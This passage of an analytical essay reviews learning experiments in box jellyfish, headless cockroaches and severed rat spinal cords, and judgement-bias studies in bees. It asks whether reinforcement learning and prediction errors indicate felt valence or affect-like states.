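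Neither experiment shows whether the slug's own neurons subtract predictions from outcomes. The serotonin signal reaches several defensive reflexes, including tail withdrawal, whereas the dopamine experiments concern feeding.

### A jellyfish that learns from collisions

Box jellyfish have no central brain. According to *Setting the Pace*, they have four integrating centres called rhopalia, one in each quarter of the body, linked by a nerve net and a ring nerve. The Caribbean species *Tripedalia cystophora* has 24 eyes clustered on its rhopalia. It hunts among mangrove roots that could tear its delicate skin. When a root comes into view, the jellyfish pulses faster and shapes the opening of its bell to turn away.

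Bielecki, Dam Nielsen and colleagues put jellyfish in a round tank with grey and white stripes on the wall (*Associative learning in the box jellyfish Tripedalia cystophora*, 2023). The low-contrast grey stripes looked like distant roots, so the animals swam too close and bumped into the wall. Within seven and a half minutes, they kept about 50% further from the wall on average, made four times as many successful turns and touched the wall half as often.

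The researchers also removed single rhopalia, each with roughly 1,000 neurons, and showed them moving grey bars. At first the rhopalia did not send out the signals that make the animal turn, but they did after the researchers paired the bars with weak electrical pulses that imitated a collision. A rhopalium can therefore learn without the rest of the animal.

This finding overturned the usual view. The 2021 review *What Behavioral Abilities Emerged at Key Milestones in Human Brain Evolution?* had found only one report of associative learning in the group that contains jellyfish and sea anemones. That report was on an anemone, and later experiments did not replicate its result.

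The jellyfish experiments did not identify a modulator. The collision signal might change the synapses directly or cause neurons to release a chemical that does. The experiments also did not test for prediction errors. Collisions become rarer as the animal learns, so learning would slow down even if it were driven by the collisions themselves rather than by prediction errors. The learning serves one behaviour, steering away from obstacles.

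### Headless cockroaches

Horridge (1962), in *Learning of leg position by the ventral nerve cord in headless insects*, hung headless cockroaches in pairs with a leg of each above salt water. When one animal, now usually called the master, lowered its leg into the water, it completed a circuit and both animals got a shock. The other, "yoked" animal got the same shocks wherever its own leg was. Horridge then rewired the animals so that each controlled its own shocks. The former masters held their legs up and got fewer shocks than the animals that had been yoked. Eisenstein and Cohen (1965) later reported the same kind of learning in an isolated ganglion, one of the clusters of neurons along an insect's body.

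Church and Lerner objected that the training stage can produce a difference between master and yoked animals even if neither learns. Grau, Huie and colleagues (2012) explain why in *Impact of Behavioral Control on the Processing of Nociceptive Stimulation*. Suppose shocks simply make a leg jerk upwards, and legs fall back at varying speeds. The master's leg gets a shock as soon as it touches the water. If the yoked animal's leg falls first, it stays in the water until the master's leg falls too. The yoked leg therefore spends longer in the water without any learning. Horridge's second stage is less open to this objection because all the animals were then under the same rule.

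Horridge's method tests only the position of a leg and does not reveal a modulator or an error signal. The headless flies described earlier add little on these points, because they too learned to lift a leg.

### Learning in a severed spinal cord

Researchers have studied spinal learning in more detail in rats. They cut the cord in the upper back, which leaves the hind legs and tail connected to the lower cord but not to the brain. *Updating perspectives on spinal cord function* (Grau, Hudson and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment in which Thompson's group paired weak stimulation of one leg nerve with strong stimulation of another, which made the leg bend. After the pairings, the weak stimulus made the leg bend more than it did in animals that got the two stimuli separately. This increase did not occur when the strong stimulus came first, and the response faded when the weak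 stimulus came alone.

Grau, Salinas and colleagues showed that the spinal cord can also learn to dampen its response to noxious stimuli. In *Associative Learning and Memory for an Antinociceptive Response in the Spinalized Rat* (1990), they paired weak stimulation of one hind leg with a strong tail shock. After 30 pairings, rats were slower to flick their tails away from heat when given the leg stimulus than when given a stimulus that had never been paired with the shock. Allen, Grau and Meagher drew on this work in *The Lower Bounds of Cognition* (2009) to examine what learning in the cord implies for theories of mind.

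Grau's group also adapted Horridge's method. The rats lay in a tube with their hind legs hanging down and a contact electrode on one foot. When the foot touched a salt solution, a shock to a muscle in the leg made it bend. To avoid Church and Lerner's objection, the researchers measured how long the leg stayed up:

average flexion = (60 seconds − time in the solution) ÷ (number of flexions + 1)

The researchers calculated average flexion duration for each minute of a 30-minute session. If a leg touches the solution 29 times in a minute, for 0.08 seconds each time, its average flexion lasts 1.9 seconds; with five such touches, the average is 9.9 seconds. The master rats' flexions grew longer, while the yoked rats' did not. If the masters had been responding only mechanically, they would have bent their legs more often than their yoked partners, which should have made their flexions shorter.

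Timing matters as much here as in the fly. When Grau and colleagues delayed the start of each shock by 100 milliseconds, the rats did not learn, whether or not the end was delayed too. Delaying only the end made no difference. The rats therefore learned from the start of the shock rather than from relief when it stopped. The researchers suggest that signals about the leg's position act as a cue for the shock, so a falling leg starts to bend again as it nears the position where the shock came.

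The cord has no known equivalent of the fly's dopamine neurons. The serotonin fibres that normally dampen the cord's responses to noxious stimuli come from the brain, so the cut removes their influence. The learning depends on NMDA receptors, which open fully only when a synapse releases transmitter while the receiving cell is already strongly active. The shock signal can therefore change synapses by exciting the cells directly, without a separate teaching neuron. BDNF, a protein that affects the growth and strength of synapses, modulates the learning, but the shock signal itself appears to be unprocessed sensory input.

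The training also has to suit the reflex. Experimenters can't use the same shock to teach the cord to extend the leg instead of bending it, or train the same response with a variety of reinforcers. Shocks that were too weak lost their effect, and very strong ones produced only mechanical responses.

Part of the rats' lasting bias against the leg position that brought the shock may be stored outside the central nervous system. After 30 minutes of training, numbing the spinal cord, cutting the nerve to the muscle or removing the part of the cord needed for learning did not stop the leg from staying bent, but a drug that blocks acetylcholine receptors on the muscle did. Training had increased the labelling of those receptors, so the connection between nerve and muscle had probably become stronger.

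Cutting the spinal cord might give it abilities that it lacks in a healthy animal. After the injury, the transmitter GABA inhibits neurons in the cord less than usual, and when researchers restored the inhibition with a drug, rats with cut cords did not learn. Grau and colleagues acknowledge that the cord may therefore be much less flexible in an uninjured adult. However, *Evidence for Spinal Conditioning in Intact Rats* (Joynes, Illich and Grau, 1997) reports that conditioning from before the cut was still present after it, which is some evidence that the uninjured cord can also learn.

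### Learned helplessness without a brain

Animals given shocks they cannot control often fail later to learn to avoid shocks they can control. Psychologists call this learned helplessness, and one explanation is that the animal has learned that nothing it does matters. Learned helplessness is a common laboratory model of depression.

The cut cord fails in a similar way. After the first session, the experimenters tested master rats, yoked rats and rats that had received no shocks, this time letting each rat control its own shocks. The masters learned faster than the untreated rats, and the yoked rats failed to learn. The untreated group was needed because the masters' head start could by itself explain a difference between masters and yoked rats. The yoked rats bent their legs more often than any other group, so they were exposed to the connection between leg position and shock many times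 without learning from it.

About 180 uncontrollable shocks in six minutes prevented learning for up to 48 hours. The deficit also appeared when the shocks went to the tail or to the leg not used in the test. Giving controllable shocks beforehand prevented the deficit. A drug that blocks opioid receptors removed it temporarily, as it does in rats with intact spinal cords.

These parallels don't show that the cord believes it lacks control. Injecting capsaicin, the chemical that makes chillies hot, into a paw causes the same deficit. Grau and colleagues think that noxious stimulation overexcites the cord's circuits until they have little capacity left to change. The shocks also made rats respond more strongly to light touch. This lasting change reaches both legs, so it comes close to an affect-like state, although the behaviours involved are mostly reflexes.

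*A comparative approach to the behavior called 'learned helplessness'* (Eisenstein and Carlson, 1997) treats the poor performance of yoked headless cockroaches as learned helplessness. If this is right, neither an insect nor a mammal needs a brain to show it, and the usual test for helplessness cannot by itself establish that an animal has a mood or a belief.

The deficit also depends on the kind of shock. Continuous shock did not cause it in rats and even protected against it. Randomly timed shocks caused it at both 180 and 900 shocks, while regularly timed shocks caused it at 180 and 360 but not at 900. The cord must therefore respond to the regularity of the shocks, and Grau's group traced this response to the circuit that produces the rhythm of stepping. When they cut the cord between that circuit and the part needed for leg learning, regular shocks became harmful again.

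### The dilemma

After a rat's spinal cord is cut, its leg can still come to avoid a position that has been followed by shock. In that narrow sense the cord has behavioural valence, but the question remains whether it also has felt valence.

If learning from reinforcement is sufficient for felt valence, then the rat's severed spinal cord, which learns from reinforcement, has unpleasant experiences that are separate from whatever the rat's brain experiences. Anyone who rejects that conclusion has to accept that reinforcement learning alone is not enough. On some theories, very simple systems can have feelings, while others add requirements that the cord cannot meet.

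Grau and colleagues write that the rats "perceive no pain", because the cut severs the fibres that carry the signal upwards. This is a good reason to think that the rat's brain feels nothing when the leg gets a shock, but it does not quite rule out feeling in the cord itself. People with complete spinal injuries also report no sensation below the injury. Their reports are weaker evidence than they first appear, because the part of the nervous system that could report a feeling is no longer connected to the cord below the injury.

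Most researchers take learning in the spinal cord as a reason to doubt that learning indicates valence. Rethink Priorities concludes that simple conditioning may be little evidence of valenced experience, partly because the spinal cord can be conditioned and partly because people often become conditioned without being aware of it. *Animal pain* (Allen, 2004) likewise uses spinal learning as evidence that responses to noxious stimuli do not in themselves indicate pain. These arguments apply equally to the fly's avoidance in the T-maze.

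### Do these preparations lack a prediction error?

A defender of error theories can reply that the dilemma depends on defining reinforcement learning too loosely. On this view, felt valence requires a true prediction error, and a cord that strengthens a reflex after each shock doesn't compute one. The table shows what the evidence supports.

| Preparation | Teaching signal | Error or raw signal | What the signal affects |
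|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | Serotonin and dopamine | A raw signal is enough | Odour choice, movement and feeding |
| Sea slug, withdrawal | Serotonin | A raw signal is enough | Several defensive reflexes |
| Sea slug, feeding | Dopamine | Raw, as the experimenters set it | Biting |
| Box jellyfish | None identified | Unknown | Steering |
| Headless cockroach | None identified | A raw signal is enough | Leg position |
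| Severed rat cord, leg training | No separate modulator identified | A raw signal is enough | One reflex |
| Severed rat cord, paired stimuli | No separate modulator identified | Disputed | Leg and tail reflexes |

The reply is strongest for leg training, where shocks stop once the leg stays up, so learning slows without any subtraction. Some of the cord's learning about paired stimuli may not involve prediction either. A reflex normally weakens when a harmless stimulus repeats, and pairing the stimulus with a shock can slow that weakening. The paired stimulus then produces a larger response than an unpaired one, even though the cord has formed no new link between the stimulus and the shock. Grau and Joynes (2005), in *A Neural-Functionalist Approach to Learning*, argue more generally that the cord's rules for learning such relations differ from the brain's.

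Other results from the cord are harder to dismiss. The rats in the tail-flick experiments showed overshadowing: they learned less about a weak cue when it was presented with a stronger one. The delta rule predicts this if the two cues share one error. Suppose the shock is −1 and the learning rate is 0.1 for the weak cue and 0.4 for the strong one. After ten trials alone, the weak cue predicts −0.65. After ten trials with the strong cue, it predicts −0.20, because the strong cue has removed most of the error. If a raw signal drove learning instead, the rats would learn equally well about the weak cue in both cases, unless the strong cue also made it harder to detect.

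Blocking would be better evidence, since the two cues need not differ in strength. Grantome, a database of research grants, lists a 1994 paper by Illich, Salinas and Grau titled *Latent inhibition, overshadowing, and blocking of a conditioned antinociceptive response in spinalized rats*. But Grau and colleagues' 2024 review cites only latent inhibition and overshadowing in the spinal cord, not blocking, so the evidence for blocking is less secure than the title suggests. In latent inhibition, a cue becomes harder to learn about after the animal has met it alone. The simple delta rule does not predict this, because a new cue presented alone produces zero error.

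If the cord does show blocking, it may have a simple way to subtract the expected shock from the actual one. The rats had learned to respond less to noxious stimulation when the cue came. If the cue also dampens the signal from the shock that follows, an expected shock produces a weaker teaching signal than a surprising one. Fanselow (1998), in *Pavlovian Conditioning, Negative Feedback, and Blocking*, proposed a similar loop for fear learning in intact animals, in which the body's own opioids dampen the shock signal. Such a loop would give the cord something close to r − V without any neuron that resembles a dopamine neuron.

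Blocking does not always come from a prediction error, however. Merritt, Melkis and colleagues (2019) found blocking in *C. elegans*, and their experiments with mutants suggested that the worms stored a memory of the second cue but failed to retrieve it. Blocking in a slug or a severed cord could have the same cause.

The helplessness experiments also count against explaining the deficit as a form of blocking by the background. On that explanation, the cord would learn from uncontrollable shocks to expect shocks in general, so later ones would no longer be surprising and it would learn nothing from them. Continuous shock should then cause the deficit too, but it prevents it. Capsaicin does cause the deficit, which it should not do if expecting electric shocks is what matters.

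Regular timing does produce something like a prediction. When the researchers left out half of 720 regularly timed shocks at random, the cord recovered its ability to learn, although 360 shocks with none left out impaired it. For this to work, the gaps had to stay in step with the rhythm, which fits an internal oscillator that keeps time through a missing shock. Under an error theory, however, valence depends on whether an outcome was better or worse than expected, and these results don't show that a missing shock counted as good for the cord.

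On present evidence, a defender can reasonably doubt that the severed cord computes a signed prediction error, but it is hard to treat the fly differently. The fly's behaviour suggests that it computes such errors, while the recordings from its dopamine neurons are mixed. Requiring clear recordings of an error would exclude the fly for now, and accepting behaviour such as overshadowing as sufficient might include the cord. To include the fly and exclude the cord, a defender would do better to point to differences that experiments have already established, such as the number of behaviours that one teaching signal can change.

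## Affect-like states in bees: the experiments and the rival explanations

A single good or bad event can change how an intact bee responds to unrelated cues, whereas a shock to a severed spinal cord changes a few reflexes. Some researchers treat the change in bees as evidence of an affect-like state, meaning a lasting change across several behaviours that resembles the effect of a mood or emotion in people, whether or not the animal feels anything.

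Most of the evidence comes from the judgement bias test. The experimenter teaches animals that one cue comes with a reward and that another comes with a punishment, a smaller reward or nothing. The experimenter then gives some of the animals a good or bad experience and tests all of them with a cue halfway between the two. Researchers call an animal optimistic if it treats the halfway cue like the better one and pessimistic if it treats it like the worse one.

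The test grew out of findings that people in worse moods expect worse outcomes from ambiguous situations (Mendl 2026, *Shared feelings?*). Experimenters first adapted it for rats and have since used it in more than 200 studies of mammals, birds, fish, cephalopods and insects. Mendl suggests that this bias might be useful because a recent bad event is evidence of dangerous surroundings, which makes it sensible to expect the worse outcome from an ambiguous cue.

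This bias should be easier to see with a halfway cue than with a clear one. Suppose a bee's starting estimate of the chance of a reward is 50%, and a clear cue is 50 times likelier to appear when there is a reward than when there isn't. The clear cue raises the estimate to 98%. If a bad experience lowers the starting estimate to 20%, the clear cue still raises it to 93%. A halfway cue is equally likely with or without a reward, so it leaves the estimate at 50%, or at 20% after the bad experience.

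### Shaken honeybees

Honeybees were the first invertebrates to be given the test. In *Agitated Honeybees Exhibit Pessimistic Cognitive Biases*, Bateson, Desire and colleagues (2011) harnessed bees and taught them to extend the proboscis to a blend of two odours that came with sugar solution. The same odours in reversed proportions came with bitter quinine or, for some bees, a weaker sugar solution. After six trials with each blend, the researchers shook half of the bees for a minute on a laboratory mixer to imitate a predator breaking into the nest. Within five minutes they began testing 69 unshaken and 78 shaken bees on the two trained blends and three intermediate ones, without food.

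Shaken bees responded less than unshaken bees to the worse blend and to the intermediate blend closest to it. Both groups responded about equally to the better blend (p = 0.706), so the shaking had not simply put the bees off food or dulled their sense of smell. Bateson and colleagues concluded that shaken bees were more likely to expect punishment.

However, the shaken and unshaken bees differed most in their response to the worse blend, which they had already encountered. Shaken bees mistakenly extended the proboscis to it less often than unshaken bees did. The shaking may therefore have helped them tell the odours apart, as Procenko, Read and Nityananda (2024) point out in *Physically stressed bees expect less reward in an active choice judgement bias test*. The better blend was also the same for every bee in Bateson and colleagues' experiment, so the shaking might have changed how bees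 respond to one of the two odours.

The researchers also measured four signalling chemicals in the blood of other bees about five minutes after shaking. They had 12 samples from unshaken bees and 13 from shaken bees, each pooled from 5 to 15 animals.

| Chemical | Unshaken bees | Shaken bees | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dopamine | 8.42 micromolar | 4.30 micromolar | −49% |
| Octopamine | 87.9 nanomolar | 63.4 nanomolar | −28% |
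| Serotonin | 2.38 nanomolar | 0.78 nanomolar | −67% |
| Tyramine | 14.4 nanomolar | 12.8 nanomolar | Not significant |

Octopamine carries the sugar signal in honeybees, and bees need dopamine to learn that an odour comes with quinine. Blood levels of both fell, so the measurements don't show a shift from reward signalling to punishment signalling. Blood levels may also differ from the amounts that neurons release at particular synapses, and nobody tested whether restoring the chemicals would remove the bias.

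### A drop of sugar

Solvi, Baciadonna and Chittka looked for the opposite bias in 2016. They trained 24 bumblebees to enter a cylinder that held a 30% sugar solution and to stay out of one that held only water. The cylinders were on opposite sides of the arena, under cards of different colours. Before the test, half of the bees got a 5-microlitre drop of 60% sugar solution in the tunnel to the arena, less than a twentieth of what their stomachs hold. Some of the test cards had intermediate colours and positions.

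Bees given the drop took about 50 seconds to enter the cylinder under the halfway card, and bees without it took roughly 100, according to Science News' *Primitive signs of emotions spotted in sugar-buzzed bumblebees* (2016). The drop made no significant difference with the two trained cards or with the two untrained cards that were each closer to one of them.

The researchers then tested whether the drop of sugar also affected how bees recover from a fright. They trained 35 bumblebees to visit a feeder, gave some of them the drop, and ten seconds later trapped each bee under a sponge for three seconds to imitate a crab spider's attack. The bees that had drunk the sugar went back to foraging sooner (p = 0.0008). One event thus changed two behaviours, and the severed cord's teaching signal has not been shown to do this outside reflexes.

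Both results might simply reflect appetite. A bee that has just tasted good food may become more eager to forage, enter an ambiguous cylinder sooner, and return to the feeder sooner after a fright. Baracchi, Lihoreau and Giurfa (2017), in *Do Insects Have Emotions?*, prefer this explanation. They note that the drop warmed the bees' thoraxes, and a warmer thorax is a known sign of a stronger drive to forage.

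Solvi and colleagues had tested for general excitement and found that twelve bees that had drunk the drop flew to a feeder no faster than twelve that had not. Baracchi and colleagues reply that the arena was too small to reveal a difference in speed. It was 61 centimetres long, and a bumblebee flying at its usual 4 to 5 metres a second would cross it in about 0.15 seconds.

In a better control, Solvi and colleagues trained another 24 bees to feed under a blue card, then tested them with two new cards that were not intermediate between cues they had learned. The drop did not make the bees quicker or more willing to explore these cards. This is evidence against a general rise in eagerness, but a stronger appetite might still affect bees' responses only to cues that resemble a known source of food.

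Chittka, Skeels and colleagues (2025), in *The exploration of consciousness in insects*, reply that motivation is itself a mental state, so the objection replaces one emotion-related explanation with another. That may be true, but it makes the test less informative about valence. Hunger also makes animals keen to find food, though people don't usually find it pleasant. If increased appetite can produce an optimistic score, the score does not show that the animal is in a good state.

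Another objection is that the sugar may have changed the bees' behaviour by giving them energy. The neuroscientist Ralph Adolphs told Science News that he suspected such a metabolic effect, and Geraldine Wright, who had worked on the shaken honeybees, was also unconvinced by the flight measurements. A drop of water would not have been a fair comparison, because bees don't value water as they value sugar. An experiment that puts a bee in a good state without feeding it would answer this objection better.

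### Peak shift

A third explanation is peak shift, an effect known from the psychology of learning. An animal that has learned to tell a rewarded cue from a similar unrewarded one often responds most strongly to a new cue that differs from the unrewarded cue slightly more than the rewarded cue does. For example, someone who learns that orange berries are sweet and red ones are bitter may reach first for a berry that is yellower than any sweet berry they have eaten.

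A common account of peak shift is that training creates two curves. One is the animal's tendency to approach cues that resemble the rewarded one, and the other is its tendency to hold back from cues that resemble the unrewarded one. The animal's response is the first minus the second. The table uses invented numbers for six colours from green (A) to blue (F), after an animal has learned that C comes with sugar and F does not. Responses below zero count as zero.

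| Colour | Attraction | Inhibition | Response | Narrower inhibition | New response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| B | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| C (rewarded) | 10 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| D | 9 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 7 |
| E | 5 | 8 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| F (unrewarded) | 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

At first the animal responds most to B. If the inhibition around F then becomes narrower, the peak moves back to C and the response to D rises from 4 to 7, while the response to F stays at zero. An experimenter who tested only the colours from C to F would see a stronger response to an ambiguous colour and could take it for optimism.

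Strang and Muth (2023), in *Judgment bias may be explained by shifts in stimulus response curves*, tested this idea on 96 bumblebees in three experiments. In the first, they trained 32 bees with C rewarded and F unrewarded until the bees made eight correct choices out of ten. They then held each bee in a tube for two minutes and gave half the bees 5 microlitres of 50% sugar solution. Finally, they let the bees visit 24 empty flowers, four of each colour, and counted each bee's first 20 visits.

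Bees that had drunk the sugar made about 1.6 more visits to the ambiguous colour D (p = 0.041) and about 1.5 fewer to B, on the far side of the rewarded colour (p = 0.058). The increase at D is the bias, but the usual test would have missed the decrease at B. Strang and Muth argue that an increased appetite would have made bees more willing to visit B as well.

That argument is weaker than it looks, because a bee that makes more of its 20 visits to one colour must make fewer to the others. If bees distribute 20 visits in proportion to the responses in the table, the narrower inhibition raises visits to D from 3.1 to 4.5 and lowers visits to B from 6.9 to 5.8, even though the response to B has not changed. Still, a broad increase in willingness should have spread visits to colours on both sides of C, but visits to A did not rise.

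In the other two experiments, Strang and Muth tried to remove peak shift. They trained 32 bees with the rewarded colour C alone, so the bees had no unrewarded colour to avoid. They trained the last 32 with D rewarded and F unrewarded, a pair of colours that were closer together. These bees strongly preferred D over every other colour. The sugar did not significantly change which colours the bees visited in either experiment.

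These results fit the peak shift explanation but don't establish it. The reported comparisons between the groups (p = 0.788 and p = 0.735) are of total visits, which the limit of 20 made almost equal by design. The relevant test is whether the sugar changed how the bees distributed their visits across colours. Strang and Muth dropped that term from their analysis because it was not significant, but with 16 bees in each group, they could easily have missed an effect as small as the first one.

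The experiments also differed in other ways. Bees trained with C alone learned weakly and did not reliably prefer it to A or D. In the last experiment, only E lay between the trained colours, and the bees mostly rejected it. E may not have been ambiguous to them. If so, an affect-like state would not have changed their response to it either.

Peak shift also does not rule out an affect-like state. A good experience could put a bee in a state that narrows its inhibition, making it less wary of anything resembling an unrewarded flower. Strang and Muth allow that affective states may alter these curves, but their more damaging point is that other things do too. Hungry pigeons, for example, respond to a broader range of cues. This effect of hunger could explain why underfed sheep have looked optimistic in judgement bias tests and recently fed dogs have looked pessimistic.

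### Two chambers with sugar

In the experiments described so far, a bee either responds or holds back, so anything that changes its readiness to respond changes its score. Procenko and colleagues avoided this problem by making bumblebees choose between two chambers. For example, when a screen showed blue, the left chamber held a 50% sugar solution and the right held water. When it showed green, the right chamber held a 30% solution and the left held water. The colours and sides varied between bees.

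After training, 16 bees were shaken for a minute before each test, another 16 were trapped under a sponge for three seconds, and 16 were not stressed. Each bee then saw the two trained colours and three intermediate ones, with only water in the chambers. Every bee made a choice every time, and the stressed bees chose the high-reward chamber less often.

Procenko and colleagues described the choices with a model from signal detection theory, which separates how clearly an animal perceives a cue from where it draws the line between two responses:

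chance of choosing the high-reward chamber = 1 ÷ (1 + e^((C − B) ÷ σ))

C is the colour, from 1 for the high-reward colour to 5 for the low-reward one. B is the boundary at which the bee is equally likely to choose either chamber, and σ is the noise in the bee's perception, which they estimated at 0.56. The last column below gives the formula's result for the halfway colour, where C is 3.

| Treatment | Boundary | Chance of choosing high reward at the halfway colour |
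|---|---|---|
| No stress | 3.38 | 66% |
| Shaking | 2.55 | 31% |
| Trapping | 2.68 | 36% |

In the best model, the noise was the same for all three groups, so stress did not seem to make the colours harder or easier to tell apart. This addresses the objection to the honeybee experiment. All the bees also chose correctly when they saw the trained colours.

The boundary also helps answer the appetite objection. A bee that values the stronger sugar more should lean towards the high-reward chamber when it is unsure, as the unstressed bees did. If stress made both solutions equally valuable, the boundary should move back to 3. It moved past 3, so the stressed bees either valued 30% sugar more than 50% sugar or expected the high reward less often. Procenko and colleagues consider the second explanation more plausible.

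However, the size of the shift is hard to believe. The high reward came on half of the training trials, but the model fits the choices of shaken bees only if they behave as if it came on 6%, or 18% if stress made the two solutions equally valuable. This also surprised the researchers, who suggest that bees might perceive intermediate colours less clearly than the model assumes.

The researchers also measured how fast 36 other bees drank a 50% sugar solution and found no significant effect of stress (p = 0.424). This shows that the stressed bees still wanted strong sugar, but it does not test whether stress changed their preference between the two strengths. Another weakness is that the experimenter who ran the tests and scored the videos knew which bees had been stressed.

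Peak shift has no obvious role here, since both trained colours were rewarded. But stress could still change how widely a bee applies what it learned about each colour, so the experiment does not rule out every explanation based on response curves.

The trapped bees also chose faster than unstressed bees. Solvi and colleagues took faster responses as a sign of optimism, but the trapped bees' choices were pessimistic, so speed alone is a poor guide to whether a bee is in a good or bad state.

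### Bees that meet a fed bee

Romero-Gonzalez and colleagues, in *Positive affective contagion in bumblebees* (2025), studied the effect of sugar on bees that had not just drunk any. They trained bumblebees to expect sugar from flowers of one colour and water from flowers of another. Before each test, a bee spent 30 seconds with another bee that had just drunk a drop of sugar solution, or with one that had not. Each group had 24 bees.

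Bees that had met a fed bee landed on flowers of the halfway colour sooner than bees that had met an unfed one, and about as soon as bees that had drunk the sugar themselves. The sugar's metabolic effects can't explain this directly. The effect disappeared when the bees met in the dark. It appeared when a long transparent partition separated them, but not when the partition was short. Romero-Gonzalez and colleagues suggest the long partition forced the bees closer together. Mendl notes that they could check this by measuring how long each pair spent near each other.

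This experiment does not rule out the appetite explanation. A bee that has just found good food may move differently, and another bee could benefit from treating this as a sign of available food and becoming more ready to forage. Bumblebees forage more when experimenters add sugar to their colony.

A second version of the experiment is harder to explain by appetite alone, because the bees had to choose between two arms of a T-shaped maze, one of which had held stronger sugar in training. With 48 bees in each group, those in the reward group chose the high-reward arm more often when shown the ambiguous colour. Mendl describes these as bees that had drunk the sugar themselves, but the study's data files label the groups as bees that had met a rewarded or an unrewarded bee. If the labels are right, the maze result supports the transfer between bees, and no one has used this kind of test to confirm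 the effect of drinking the sugar.

### Injured and infected bees

Kuszewska, Żmuda and Gajda (2025), in *Age and attitude*, found that injured and diseased honeybees behaved less pessimistically, the opposite of what we would expect if bad events make bees pessimistic. They pierced the thoraxes of some bees and put others to sleep with carbon dioxide for half an hour. Both treatments shortened the bees' lives. A day later they trained 389 bees, including an untreated group, with sugar and salt solutions and tested them much as Bateson and colleagues had. The injured and anaesthetised bees were more likely to extend the proboscis to ambiguous odours, as were bees infected with *Nosema*, a gut parasite. "Rebel" workers, which develop without a queen and live longer, were less likely to do so.

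Kuszewska and colleagues attribute the optimistic scores of their injured or infected bees to shorter life expectancy. A bee with little time left loses less by taking a risk, and earlier experiments had found that such bees start foraging sooner and forage in worse weather. This explanation fits the results, but it means that an optimistic score can follow from a harmful event. Bateson and colleagues also shook their bees after training, whereas these bees were injured or infected before it, so injury or infection could have changed what they learned.

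A bee's score may also depend on its own lasting tendencies. To find out how much it does, Baciadonna and Nityananda (2026) gave untreated bumblebees a choice test in three sessions (*Temporal consistency of judgement biases in bumblebees*).

### Rolling balls

Experimenters reported in 2022 that bumblebees repeatedly roll small balls without getting food for it. According to Chittka and colleagues, the bees went out of their way to return to the balls, and young bees rolled them more than older ones, much as young mammals play more than adults. Baciadonna, Macri and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring emotional expression in invertebrates*, add that bees learned to associate a neutral cue with ball rolling.

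Appetite for sugar and sugar's metabolic effects are less of a confound in ball rolling, since the activity itself seems to be the reward. Ball rolling therefore has positive behavioural valence. But the bees' preference for it doesn't show that rolling leaves them in a state that changes other behaviours, so the preference alone isn't evidence of an affect-like state. A judgement bias test after a session of rolling could show whether other behaviours change. Rolling might also be an inborn habit that helps young bees practise handling objects, which would explain why it evolved without settling whether bees enjoy it.

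### Is the surprise what matters?

Solvi and colleagues called their drop of sugar unexpected, and a prediction error is largest when a reward is unexpected. It is therefore tempting to conclude that positive prediction errors put the bees in a positive state. The experiments don't show this, because the bees that got the surprise also got more sugar. If the drop is worth 1, the possible combinations are:

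| What the bee expects | What it gets | Prediction error | Raw reward signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Drop | +1 | 1 |
| Drop | Drop | 0 | 1 |
| Drop | Nothing | −1 | 0 |
| Nothing | Nothing | 0 | 0 |

All the sugar experiments above compare the first row with the last, where the two signals lead to the same prediction. None varied what the bees expected while keeping the sugar the same. Comparing the first two rows would do this. Comparing the last two would be even better, because neither group would get any sugar, and only an error signal would make the disappointed bees pessimistic. The stress experiments didn't vary expectation either, since no bee learned to expect the shaking or the trap.

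The 2016 experiment may partly test whether prediction errors or a raw reward signal caused the bias. Strang and Muth note that the bees got sugar before each test cue, so later drops were probably less surprising than the first. If prediction errors caused the bias, it should have weakened over the session, whereas a raw reward signal could have kept it steady. The order of the ambiguous cues varied between bees, so the existing data might show whether the bias weakened.

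In Procenko and colleagues' model, stress lowers the bee's estimate of the chance of a high reward, which changes the prediction rather than the prediction error. A pessimistic bee that then finds strong sugar should get a larger positive error than an optimistic one, because it expected less. Anyone who identifies valence with prediction error has to explain how a bad state can consist of low predictions when low predictions make good surprises more likely.

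### What fluphenazine blocks

The evidence for dopamine comes from drugs that Solvi and colleagues put on bees' bodies 15 minutes before the drop of sugar. They repeated the fright experiment with 20 bees in each group. Bees given fluphenazine, a dopamine blocker, took longer to resume foraging than bees given only the solvent (p = 0.039). Mianserin, used to block octopamine, and yohimbine, used to block serotonin, had no significant effect. Another 16 bees given fluphenazine but no sugar took about as long as bees in the earlier experiment that had neither, so the drug does not seem to slow recovery by itself. In the judgement bias test, fluphenazine also made sugar-fed bees slower to enter the cylinder under the halfway card.

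These results show that the sugar's effect depends on something fluphenazine blocks, most likely dopamine signaling. But the experiments did not rule out the drug's other possible targets. In mammals, fluphenazine also binds to some receptors for serotonin, histamine and adrenaline, and insect octopamine receptors are related to the adrenaline receptors. Testing a second dopamine blocker with a different structure, or silencing the gene for a dopamine receptor, would help distinguish these possibilities.

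The comparison drugs don't settle the matter either. Baracchi and colleagues object that mianserin acts mainly on serotonin receptors, so its lack of effect does not rule out a role for octopamine. They find the dopamine result puzzling because octopamine neurons carry the sugar signal in bees. Their objection also weakens some of the evidence for octopamine's role, since Farooqui and colleagues' honeybee experiments relied partly on mianserin. The findings would be consistent if octopamine acts before dopamine in bees, as it does in flies.

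Baciadonna and colleagues write in their 2026 review that unexpected sugar raised dopamine levels in the 2016 experiment. Solvi and colleagues reported the effects of blocking dopamine receptors with fluphenazine but no measurement of dopamine, so the rise is an inference. Baciadonna worked on the 2016 experiments, and two co-authors of the review, Baracchi and Giurfa, criticised them. The review links the effect to a dopamine system for "wanting", which drives animals to seek rewards. On that interpretation, the fluphenazine result fits increased appetite as well as it fits a positive mood.

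Fluphenazine was probably still active during the test, so it could have blocked either a dopamine signal that the sugar caused or dopamine that the bee needed later to approach an uncertain cue. Only the first would be the kind of teaching signal that error theories need. Experimenters could distinguish the two by giving the drug after the sugar and just before the test. If the bias survived, dopamine would matter mainly when the sugar arrived, but if the bias disappeared, the bees would need dopamine to act on the state, whatever had produced it.

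## From a brief teaching signal to a lasting state

A bee that has drunk a drop of sugar makes different choices minutes later, but the teaching signal is much shorter. When Huang and colleagues gave flies 0.2-second shock pulses, the extra firing of the dopamine neurons fell off once each pulse ended. Dopamine can weaken synapses for hours, but that change mostly affects the response to one odour. An affect-like state must outlast the event and also change how the animal responds to unrelated things.

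### Mood as an average of surprises

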